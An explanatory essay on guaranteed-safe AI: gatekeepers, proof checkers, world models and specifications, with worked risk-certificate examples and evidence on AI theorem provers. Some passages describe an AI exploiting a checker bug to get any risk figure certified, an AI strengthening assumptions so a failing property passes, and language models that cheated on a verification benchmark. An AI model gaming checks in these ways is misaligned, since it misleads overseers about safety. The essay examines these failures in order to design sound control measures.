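# Which component is the bottleneck for guaranteed-safe AI

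## The proposal and the four candidate bottlenecks

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs that would use mathematical proof to keep powerful AI systems within agreed limits. Such a system may act only when a machine-checked argument shows that the action meets a formal statement of safety, relative to a mathematical model of the part of the world that the action affects. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and drew together several earlier proposals, including the plan in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) to build AI out of software that carries its own safety proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the design through its £59m Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*).

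Developers judge their most capable AI models largely by evaluations and by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues object that such testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, for example, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. The proof they propose would cover every case that its model of the world allows, including cases nobody thought to test. Somebody has to write that model and the safety statement, find the proof, and trust the program that checks it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects no strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term.

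### One action, from proposal to release

ARIA (2024) had in mind applications such as balancing electricity grids. Suppose a grid operator asks an AI system to schedule the batteries in one region, and the AI proposes to discharge one of them at full power for the next fifteen minutes. The operator does not trust the AI, which may be mistaken or may be pursuing a different goal. The design is meant to work in either case, because the AI cannot control the battery directly.

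Before any of this happens, people write a *world model* and a *safety specification*. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the grid, it is a set of equations that take a battery command and give the resulting current in each line and the frequency of the supply. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. In this example, it requires that no line carry more than its rated current and that the frequency stay within its legal band. The specification can refer only to what the world model represents, so if the model has no variable for the hospital at the end of the line, the specification cannot include a requirement to protect it.

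Along with the command, the AI submits a proof that the command satisfies the specification when fed into the world model. A small trusted program, the *proof checker*, checks each step of the proof and accepts or rejects it. The *gatekeeper* sits between the AI and the world and acts on the result. If the proof is accepted, the gatekeeper sends the command to the battery. If the proof has a gap or is missing, the gatekeeper blocks the command and the grid continues under its ordinary controller. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) used "gatekeeper" for something more ambitious, a targeted AI that people and frontier AI would build together, but the guarantee depends on the rule that only commands with accepted proofs get through.

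Dalrymple and colleagues also want a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares observations with the world model after release and triggers a fallback when they disagree. On the grid, it would detect that the measured frequency had left the range that the equations allow, and would hand control to a simpler backup system. The backup must also be trustworthy, since simply switching off can be dangerous, as in their example of the controller of a moving car. They also suggest that approval might last only for a limited period, so that each proof covers a shorter time.

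In this story, no one had to understand the neural network that produced the battery command. The guarantee concerns the system's output relative to a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that the AI itself may remain uninterpretable. Because the gatekeeper checks outputs, it does not need to verify the network's weights, which are the subject of a common objection. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in a talk (*Formal Verification is Overrated*) that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, and he is probably right.

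This workaround is not always available. If a neural network controls the battery second by second, with no check on each command, the proof has to cover the network's behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this difficulty differently. They expect that neural networks will discover algorithms, that AI will rewrite those algorithms as conventional code with a proof attached, and that only the code will run.

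### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They add three conditions.

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. For the grid, this might be a ceiling on how many blackouts of a given size may occur per year.
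- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A full proof qualifies, and so does a bound on the probability of failure or a demonstration that the estimate converges on the right answer as computation increases.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of too many where feasible.

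The condition on the verifier is the only one a machine can settle by checking a proof. Whether the blackout ceiling is right and whether the equations leave anything out are questions about people and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues know this, and grade each of the three components on a scale of rigour instead of treating it as present or absent.

Their appendix puts the definition in symbols. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which for the grid could be the probability that every line stays within its rating. The verifier V computes a range V(π, m) for that number, and the system qualifies if the range lies inside some permissible set,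 such as all values above an agreed floor.

The definition of m uses a set to allow *nondeterminism*, meaning that the model may include several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A proof must then cover all of them. For example, the model may allow evening demand to fall anywhere between two figures without specifying which values are likelier. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate.

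The verifier can also return a useless range. For example, a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of a blackout is always correct, but it gives the grid operator no information. A guarantee that is true but too weak to be useful is called a *vacuous guarantee*.

### Why finding a proof and checking it are separate problems

In the paper, "verifier" covers both producing the guarantee and checking it, but the two jobs are better kept apart. An untrusted AI can do the *proof search*, which is the work of finding a proof. It can try a million arguments that the battery command is safe, nearly all of them wrong, and do no harm as long as the checker catches the wrong ones. Tegmark and Omohundro explain that checking is much easier than searching because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the permitted length, whereas a program that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal language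 for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to its input. They would allow AI to write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

When proof search fails, the gatekeeper receives no proof and refuses, so the operator loses a useful action. A failure of the checker is worse, because an unsafe command then goes out with a guarantee attached. Better-trained provers, more computing power and larger libraries of past proofs all help with search, but none of them repairs a faulty checker, and a stronger AI may even be more likely to find the fault. A checker needs short code, independent scrutiny and hardware that nobody has tampered with.

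The search can give the checker a textbook proof or any other *certificate*, meaning a mathematical object whose validity implies the safety claim and which is easier to check than to find. The standard example in control engineering is the Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of a system a number, similar to an energy, that falls as the system moves. A valid Lyapunov function for the grid proves that the grid settles down again after a disturbance. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 restatement of ARIA's programme, Ammann expects AI to train neural networks to serve as certificates for systems where nobody could write one by hand.

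### Soundness, and what the proof leaves to trust

*Soundness* has different meanings for checkers and world models. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs; if it accepted a proof of 0 = 1, it would accept a proof of anything. A world model is sound if it includes everything that can happen and matters to the specification. A power grid model that omits line failures during storms is unsound, even if it is accurate in calm weather.

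A world model can be sound without being precise. A *sound over-approximation* is one that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. For example, a grid model that lets every household draw any current up to the limit of its main fuse covers whatever demand occurs tonight, along with many patterns of demand that will never occur. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives sound over-approximation, across a wide range of application domains, as the ultimate goal of the programme's theory teams. But the extra possibilities can make safety impossible to prove. If every household may draw the maximum at once, a line may overload no matter what the batteries do, and then no command can be proved safe. Much of the disagreement over world modelling is about whether a model of a complicated setting can be sound and still allow useful proofs.

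The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. For the battery command, it includes the equations, the limits in the specification, the checker and the computer it runs on, the meters that report the grid's state, and whatever ensures that the battery executes the command the checker approved.

### The four positions

Tegmark and Omohundro see the difficulty in **proof search** and in writing code that can be proved correct. They leave the specification to people, with AI assistance, and note that even the verified operating-system kernel seL4 took a "gargantuan effort". In a comment under Dickson's essay, Omohundro calls such work laborious but expects AI to do it quickly and cheaply before long. Some evidence supports this expectation. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that AI's success rate at proving that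 existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds think the hard part is **world modelling**. Dickson grants that AI is likely to help with proving, but he sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling and specification, which he thinks pose many of the greatest challenges. Hatfield-Dodds complains that the three-part framework has only "moved [the original problem] around a bit", since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

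Others point to **specification** as the bottleneck. Ammann argues that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must understand and audit both carefully. A commenter on Dickson's essay notes that it is easy enough to specify that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but far from clear how to specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests.

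The remaining position concerns **whether the checker is sound and whether the proof matches the device**. Dickson imagines a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a flawless proof of safety, and asks how the buyer could know that the proof describes that particular machine, with its actual circuits and no hidden backdoor. Ammann raises the same worry about proofs shared between organisations, because a regulator who did not produce the verification needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question.

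Many of these authors hold more than one position. Hatfield-Dodds asks for evidence that the verification is sound as well as evidence for the model. Tegmark and Omohundro are confident in automated proving, but say that the security of their scheme depends on the hardware that checks the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann, describe modelling, specification and verification at scale as difficult problems.

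Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of examples. Tegmark and Omohundro tend to start with a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, a specification they consider quite easy to write. Dickson starts with novel viruses and political misinformation. Nobody has an adequate model of either, and perhaps nobody has even defined misinformation. Each side may be right about its own examples, and if so, the bottleneck varies by application.

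## How to test which component is binding

People can disagree about the bottleneck for the same application because they use the word for different things. Kleppmann (2025) is concerned with *cost* in *Prediction*, a blog post about formal verification. Engineers rarely prove their software correct because writing proofs takes too much skilled labour, and he thinks AI may fully automate that labour within a few years. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds is worried about *assurance*, meaning how much risk remains once somebody has a proof, and where that risk comes from. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson is concerned with *reach*, meaning which applications anyone can attempt. He thinks it would be very hard to get models and data about initial conditions that are accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees about the physical world.

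All three can be right about the same power grid. Proving might take most of the hours while most of the remaining risk comes from the equations, so a team can't judge its risk from timesheets alone.

One kind of test works for all three senses, at least as a thought experiment, which is to improve one component while holding the others fixed and see what changes. Cost is measured by total labour, assurance by the risk that remains in the actions the gatekeeper releases, and reach by the list of applications that somebody could attempt. The binding component is the one whose improvement changes the measure most, and it may differ between senses.

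### Cost

Suppose a team needs 100 weeks to build a verified battery controller: 80 for proofs and 20 for the equations, the specification and review. If an AI makes proving 100 times faster, the proofs take 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 20.8. The project is then 4.8 times faster, and 96% of the remaining time is spent on work other than proving.

The general formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. If one step takes a fraction f of the labour and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

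1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is 0.8 and s is 100, so the overall speedup is 1/0.208, or about 4.8. As s grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 5 here, so an infinitely fast prover would hardly improve on one that is 100 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the formula to AI that writes chip designs. If writing the design is 20% of the work, doing it 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235.

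The answer depends on when the team runs the test. Doubling the speed of proving saves 40 weeks before the AI arrives and less than half a week afterwards, while doubling the speed of everything else saves 10 weeks in both cases. Proving is then no longer the time bottleneck, although modelling and specification are no harder than before. Kleppmann expects the challenge to move to defining the specification correctly, and counts that as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

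Software companies have already seen something similar with ordinary code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests (changes to the code that a colleague reviews) per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, but by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that developers with AI tools raised their coding activity by up to 180% but their releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort,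 which is so far below 1 that more of one does little good without more of the other.

Neither study is about proofs, but it seems fair to infer that their findings apply to guaranteed-safe AI, since somebody still has to read the world models and specifications that go with easily produced proofs. He and colleagues also found that the share of changes later reverted stayed flat, so the thinner review did no damage that they could measure. This is less reassuring for specifications, because developers revert a change after something visibly breaks, and a missing safety requirement may break nothing for years.

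Amdahl's formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. Wang points out that real work overlaps, and that a faster step may save no time if its output then waits for a reviewer. A failed proof often reveals a mistake in the specification, so a faster prover can also speed up specification, which the formula doesn't account for. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work, notes that people may also use a faster step to take on more tasks in the same time. If proofs took less time, the battery team might verify controllers for several regions instead of finishing one region early.

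### Assurance, worked through on one example

Suppose the grid operator has a plan for how much energy the region's batteries should hold, and measures the *shortfall* against that plan in whole units. Under the AI's proposed schedule, the shortfall rises by 1 with probability 0.4 or falls by 1 with probability 0.6 every 15 minutes. A negative shortfall is a surplus, which has no limit here because ignoring the batteries' capacity simplifies the arithmetic. The shortfall starts at 2, and the grid is unsafe if it ever reaches 10. The two probabilities are the world model, and "never reach 10" is the specification.

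The AI has to supply a certificate that limits the risk. A suitable rule appears in Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every possible shortfall and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at every unsafe shortfall.
- From any safe shortfall, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.

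If all three hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe shortfall is at most V(start), the value of V at the starting point. This is because, if we ran the schedule a great many times and froze each run when it became unsafe, the average of V over all the runs would never rise, so it would stay at or below V(start). V is at least 1 in every frozen run and never below 0 in any run, so the share of frozen runs cannot exceed V(start).

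The function V(x) = 1.5^(x−10) works. It is never negative, and it equals 1 when the shortfall is 10. A rise multiplies it by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so on average one step multiplies it by 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5, which is exactly 1. At the starting shortfall of 2 it equals 1.5^(−8), or 0.039. The certificate therefore proves that the risk is at most 3.9%, which is also the exact risk here.

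Suppose the operator releases any schedule with a certified risk of 5% or less, and is right to release this one. The test then makes one component fail at a time.

| What fails | Certified limit on the risk | True risk | Result with a 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.039 | 0.039 | Released, rightly |
| Proof search | 0.23 | 0.039 | Refused, though acceptable |
| World model | 0.039 | 0.20 | Released, wrongly |
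| Specification | 0.039 | 0.088 | Released, wrongly |
| Proof checker | 0.0039 | 0.039 | Released, with ten times the certified risk |

**Proof search.** A weak search finds only V(x) = 1.2^(x−10). This certificate is valid because each step multiplies it by 0.98 on average. Its starting value is 0.23, so it proves that the risk is at most 23%, which is true but loose. Any base from 1 to 1.5 gives a valid certificate, but with a base of 1, V equals 1 everywhere and proves only that the risk is at most 100%.

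Engineers often accept a loose bound on purpose. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that barrier certificates, which are closely related, are popular because they bound the probability of safety without exhaustively calculating it. Abate and colleagues give the example of a random walk that reaches its target with probability 0.67, while their certificate proves only that the probability is at least 0.62. They also show that the exact risk, written as a function of the starting state, always satisfies the rule. A tight certificate therefore exists, but it is difficult to find and write down.

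**World model.** Suppose the real probability of a rise is 0.45. The true risk is then (0.45/0.55)^8, or 0.20, but the certified figure remains 0.039 because the checker compares V with the written model, not the batteries. If the model had used 0.45, V would have grown by a factor of 1.04 per step on average, and the checker would have rejected the certificate. An error of this size is easy to make. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) notes that people rarely know such probabilities precisely, and it constructs certificates that hold for a range of values. This is one way to widen a model to keep it sound.

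Suppose the specification says harm starts at 10, but it really starts at 8, perhaps because a hospital loses power before the rest of the region does. The true risk is then (2/3)^6, or 0.088. The model is accurate and the theorem about 10 is correct, but the operator needed a theorem about 8.

**Proof checker.** Suppose the checker has a bug and skips the condition on the expected value. It then accepts V(x) = 2^(x−10), even though one step multiplies this function by 1.1 on average, and certifies a risk of 0.0039. The bug does no harm if the risk ceiling is 5%, because the operator would have released the schedule anyway, but with a ceiling of 1% the operator releases a schedule that should have been refused. The same checker would also accept 10^(x−10), which certifies a risk of one in a hundred million, so an AI that knew about the bug could get any risk figure certified.

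### Visible and silent failures

Failed proof search makes the system less useful, and the operator notices because the schedule stays unused. David Dalrymple has said something similar about his own plan, that nobody releases a policy if a bound is too loose to justify confidence in it.

In the other three failures, the assurance of safety is false, but the operator still receives a low number and an accepted proof, exactly as when everything works. A runtime monitor can help with one of these failures, an inaccurate model. Suppose the real probability of a rise is 0.45 and the model puts it at 0.40. No single rise contradicts the model, so the monitor has to count rises and falls over several hundred steps to tell the two probabilities apart with any confidence. With steps of a quarter of an hour, that takes several days. The monitor can't help with a wrong specification or a faulty checker,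 because in both cases the grid behaves just as the model predicts.

A schedule may be refused because the prover is weak or because the schedule is too dangerous. If the operator's ceiling were 1%, no prover could validly get this schedule through, because its true risk is 3.9%. A model that allows too wide a range of behaviour also causes refusals that no prover could prevent. And as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes, some safe programs have no safety proof within a given logical theory. Blaming every refusal on proof search would therefore overstate its importance.

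Refusals also cost money, and the easiest ways to get rid of them can go unnoticed. Suppose the ceiling is 3%, so the original figure of 3.9% fails. Changing the probability of a rise from 0.40 to 0.38 lowers the best certificate to 2.0%, and the schedule passes. Moving the unsafe level from 10 to 11 also works, giving 2.6%. Wang warns of this in chip design, where an AI can "fix" a failing property by strengthening the assumptions about the environment until the counterexample becomes impossible. He proposes treating any change to the assumptions or constraints as a new version of the requirements that needs its own approval, which the AI may request but not grant.

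Better proof search can even make the outcome less safe. Suppose again that the real probability of a rise is 0.45 and the true risk is 0.20. With the weak search, the certified limit is 0.23, which happens to be correct because 1.2^(x−10) is still a valid certificate at 0.45. The operator refuses the schedule. If the search improves but the model stays the same, the certified limit drops to 0.039 and the operator releases the schedule. The project would record the new prover as a success, even though the region now runs a 20% risk that the weaker prover had kept it from taking.

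### Measuring the remaining risk

When several components are faulty, the test ranks them. Suppose the real probability of a rise is 0.45 and harm starts at 8, so the true risk is 0.30 but the certified risk is 0.039. If the team corrects only the specification, the best certificate gives 0.088, whereas correcting only the world model gives 0.20, which is much closer to the true risk. The world model is therefore the binding component in the assurance sense, although the team must correct both to reach 0.30.

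Outside a worked example nobody knows the true risk, so the team has to estimate how much each component could contribute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the world model. Take a specification that covers n steps, and suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of them. If a policy provably meets the specification relative to the model, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

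(1 − ε)^n

If a model fails independently at each step with probability ε = 0.0001, its chance of getting through n = 1000 steps without failing is (1 − ε)^n, or about 0.905. The chance of harm could therefore still be 9.5% even if the proof is flawless. Getting it below 0.1% over the same 1000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million.

The formula lets us compare components. Suppose the proof itself allows a 4% risk within the model, so that the total risk is at most about 13.5%. If the 4% is only looseness in the certificate, a perfect prover would lower the bound to 9.5%. A world model ten times as reliable would lower it to 5%, so work should start with the world model.

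The weak point is ε. No proof supplies it, so someone has to estimate it from experience, which is least informative about the events that matter most. Multiplying also assumes that ε is the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Without that assumption, the safe course is to add up the error probabilities and subtract the total from 1, which gives 0.900 instead of 0.905.

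The formula works well for a model that is nearly always right but occasionally fails outright, as when a storm brings down a line, and badly for a small error that is always present. If a shortfall rises with probability 0.45 instead of the model's 0.40, it departs from the model in about one step in twenty, so ε is 0.05. After 100 steps, the formula's lower bound on the chance of safety is below 1%. That bound is correct but nearly useless, since the true chance is about 85%.

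The specification and the checker have no comparable formula, but a team can test each by planting faults and seeing whether they are caught. For the checker, the team can submit false certificates such as 2^(x−10). For specifications, Wang suggests deliberately violating requirements and building scenarios independently, to test whether the written requirements separate intended from unintended behaviour. He adds that none of this proves a specification complete. Rejecting false certificates cannot prove a checker sound either, because soundness covers every proof that could be submitted.

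### Reach

One can test for reach by imagining that a project has a perfect version of one component and asking whether it could now do something that was previously impossible. DNA synthesisers are a good case because people have proposed two different guarantees for them. Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification, modelling or verification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticises a more ambitious proposal, which he attributes to Tegmark and Omohundro, that the synthesiser should prove its DNA safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and quantum chemistry as well.

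A perfect prover would reduce the work needed for the first guarantee but wouldn't help with the second, because the prover would need a model of what an arbitrary piece of DNA does in the human body, and nobody has one. The world model is therefore the bottleneck for the second guarantee in the reach sense, even if proving takes most of the labour on the first.

Labour figures can mislead because they come from projects that somebody thought worth starting, which mostly have a manageable model and a clear specification. They include no hours spent on proving arbitrary DNA safe, for example. A survey of finished verification projects will therefore tend to show that proving took the most labour, even if many other applications failed for lack of a model before reaching the proving stage.

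Improving one component at a time can also show no benefit. Dickson's example of political misinformation lacks both an adequate model of how people form political beliefs, which is needed to predict what a message does to its readers, and an agreed definition of which messages count as misinformation. Perfecting only one would not help. When no single improvement helps, the test has to try them in pairs.

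Sometimes a team can't hold the other components fixed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract world model can make specifications easier to express and proofs easier to find, though it loses some accuracy. Conversely, if the grid team replaces one figure for regional demand with a separate model of every household, its predictions may improve while its prover stops finding proofs. The team should then try the detailed model with a stronger prover before deciding that the extra detail was useless.

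## Judging whether proof search is the bottleneck

The seL4 kernel shows how much skilled labour a hand-written proof can take. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. An Australian team finished proving seL4's C code correct in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof has 200,000 lines, about 27 for every line of code it covers. The group wrote it in Isabelle, a *proof assistant* (a program for writing formal proofs and checking every step).

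Figures like these explain why so many people thought proving was the bottleneck. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) still attributes the rarity of verified software to the need for hand-written proofs, even though it reports an AI system that may make such proofs unnecessary.

### Where the labour on seL4 went

The team's time divided roughly as follows.

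| Activity | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification of what the kernel should do | 0.3 |
| Prototype in the language Haskell, with design and testing | 2.0 |
| Tool to translate the prototype into Isabelle | 0.3 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Formal language frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof about seL4 itself | 11 |

Other counts differ a little. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including documentation. NICTA (2009), the institute that employed the team, lists 12 person-years for verifying the kernel and 10 for frameworks.

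In the table, proof took 20 of 22.8 person-years, so f in the labour formula is 0.88. Automating all of that work would have made the project about 8 times faster. This probably overstates the gain from automating proof search, because the nine person-years spent on frameworks and tools included working out what a C program means mathematically, which is closer to modelling. If AI had removed only the 11 person-years of proof about seL4 itself, the project would have been 1.9 times faster. A second kernel could reuse the tools, and the team expected it to need 6 person-years of proof and 2 of everything else, so automating proof would make that project at most 4 times faster.

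Part of those 11 years went into working out what to prove. About 8 of them were spent showing that the detailed design matched the abstract specification, and 80% of that effort went into *invariants*, which are statements that hold before and after every operation of the kernel, such as "every reference the kernel may use points to an object of the expected type". The team needed more than 150 of them. None is part of what a user wants from a kernel, so somebody had to think of each one, state it, and prove that every operation preserves it. Many tests of AI provers leave out the first two steps, because they supply the statement to be proved.

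The team also spent some of its proving time on repairs. NICTA counts 16 bugs found by testing and about 460 found by verification, roughly 150 of them in the specification. The proof also had to be updated as the team added features. One small system call took a day to write and less than a week to prove. A larger group of features, including interrupts and address spaces, took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. A grid operator who revises the world model every season would face this kind of work each time, which is a reason to want proofs that take less effort even after the first one is finished.

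So proving was the cost bottleneck for seL4, although "proving" included much work besides proof search. Whether it was too expensive depends on the alternative. NICTA estimates that ordinary engineering of a similar kernel takes 4 to 6 person-years, but it also estimates that the verified kernel cost $6 million, compared with $87 million for a conventional high-assurance certification.

### Which results count as guarantees

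A full proof is only one of the things a verifier might produce. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possibilities from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests that others can audit and compare |
| 3 | Test templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | An automated hunt for inputs that cause failures, from outside the system |
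| 5 | The same hunt, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Level 6, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

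"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verification methods by level and says that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Its definition of guaranteed-safe AI is a little looser, and also admits methods that converge on the right answer as computation increases, as levels 6 and 7 do. But an operator who stops a level 6 test after a week cannot quantify what the test missed. For formal proofs, the paper treats level 9 as enough, because people need to understand only the small proof checker, not the proof itself.

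The scale ranks guarantees by kind, not by tightness, so even a vacuous guarantee can be at level 9. Reaching that level therefore doesn't show that proof search has produced a useful guarantee.

### How an AI finds a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proofs are hard to find and easy to check rests on counting the possible sequences of steps. If a proof is 20 steps long and each step has ten plausible moves, there are 10^20 sequences to try, while checking a finished proof takes 20 steps. An AI that can narrow the ten moves to two leaves 2^20 sequences, about a million, which a computer can search. If somebody also guesses the right halfway point, the AI can search for two ten-step proofs instead, which leaves about 2,000 sequences. Real theorems have more than one proof, so these numbers overstate the difficulty, but they show why good guesses about the next move shrink the search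 so much, and why a well-chosen lemma (an intermediate result) can shrink it further.

Kan and colleagues' system, Aria, works on one lemma at a time:

1. Aria gives a general coding agent, Claude Code, a file with the lemma and the definitions it depends on. The original proof is missing.
2. The agent writes a proof.
3. The proof assistant Coq checks it step by step. If a step fails, Aria returns the line number, the error message and the statement that still needed proving.
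4. The agent revises the proof in the same conversation, up to 30 times.

In a small illustration, the lemma is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and the attempted proof uses the fact P where it needs Q. The agent receives the line that failed and the goal at that line, Q, which is enough to identify P as the wrong fact. Aria also blocks commands that leave a proof unfinished, new axioms that assume the goal, and any change to the lemma. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) has similar rules, some of them added after language models cheated.

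Accepted proofs can also become training data. The model attempts many theorems, the developers keep the proofs that the checker accepts, with no need for a person to grade them, and training makes the moves in those proofs more likely. The improved model can then prove somewhat harder theorems, and those proofs become the next round of data. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, as learning its search policy this way, through reinforcement learning.

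This training needs a large supply of formal statements, but people write most mathematics in prose. Dalrymple and colleagues would train a translator and a prover together. The translator turns a prose theorem into a formal one, and the prover tries to prove it. If the prover succeeds and the formal theorem is as useful for proving other theorems as the prose original, the developers treat the translation as correct and train the translator on it and the prover on the proof. A wrong translation could pass this test if it is true and useful. Making sure that formal statements mean what their authors intended is a problem of specification.

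Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped that the AI prover would be safe to build. It would interact only with a theorem prover and see only mathematics and computer science, so it would learn little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power. Aria uses an ordinary commercial coding agent instead. If general-purpose models turn out to be the best provers, developers lose the protection of using an isolated, specialized prover and must rely more on the checker.

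### Results in mathematics

In January 2025 Ammann cited a rise in AI success from 26% to 63% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language. Bursuc and colleagues report that the AI system Seed-Prover scored 99.6% in August 2025, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish good provers from better ones. Seed-Prover also solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, using a separate geometry engine.

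Longer proofs have followed. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean to verify two theorems about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. That is about as long as the seL4 proof, though a line of Lean may not represent the same amount of work as a line of Isabelle. Gauss also worked from a detailed plan that people had prepared for 8 dimensions and from the original paper for 24. The seL4 team had no published proof to translate, and a team verifying a new battery controller won't have one either.

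Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that proofs about software typically need longer chains of reasoning and draw on many more definitions and earlier lemmas from the same project. An olympiad problem fits on half a page and uses standard concepts. A high score on such problems is therefore weak evidence that a prover can handle software, and weaker evidence that it can handle grids.

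### Results on programs

Bursuc and colleagues tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it, which is the task that matters most to someone starting from scratch. In September 2025, models without special training succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tools for Dafny and Verus fill in many proof steps automatically, whereas a Lean user has to direct more of the proof. The percentages are not directly comparable, because well over half of the Lean tasks came from a collection of programming puzzles that was not used for the other two languages. Most tasks also ask for a single function, and a handful of the specifications have trivial solutions.

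The record on large existing systems is mixed. Before 2026, the best reported result on seL4 came from GPT-4, which proved 27% of 340 selected theorems. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model that proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. They kept the proofs of those theorems out of the training data but trained the model on other seL4 proofs, so the result applies more to extending a verified system than to starting one. The model had to write each proof in one attempt, without error messages from Isabelle. A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that language models kept failing on a representative seL4 theorem even after several rounds of error messages, though a single theorem is weak evidence.

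The strongest result is Aria's, from July 2026. Kan and colleagues tested it on Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads run at the same time and share memory. The proofs are difficult because they must cover every order in which the threads might act. Using the model Claude Opus 4.7, Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, 79% of them at the first attempt. One lemma needed 28 of the 30 retries allowed. The run took about 380 hours of model time. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas the team tried from a safety proof for Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

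Claude may have seen many of these proofs during training, because Iris has been public since 2015. Kan and colleagues reply that, trivial cases aside, Aria's proofs differ from the published ones. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved them all. Neither point fully rules out memorization. A model can remember the idea of a proof and write it out differently, and the 72 lemmas already had proofs in Coq, since they came from a project to translate Iris from Coq to Lean. A private codebase would be a better test.

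A more important limit is that people had already chosen the lemmas, stated them in a workable order, and proved nearly all of them. The hardest creative work on seL4 was finding the invariants, which Aria was not asked to do. The choice of lemmas also seems to affect Aria's results. Its first-attempt success rate was 90% on the 72 Lean lemmas and 76% on the 49 Coq originals, which break the same mathematics into larger pieces. Because the two sets also differ in language, the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the counting argument above.

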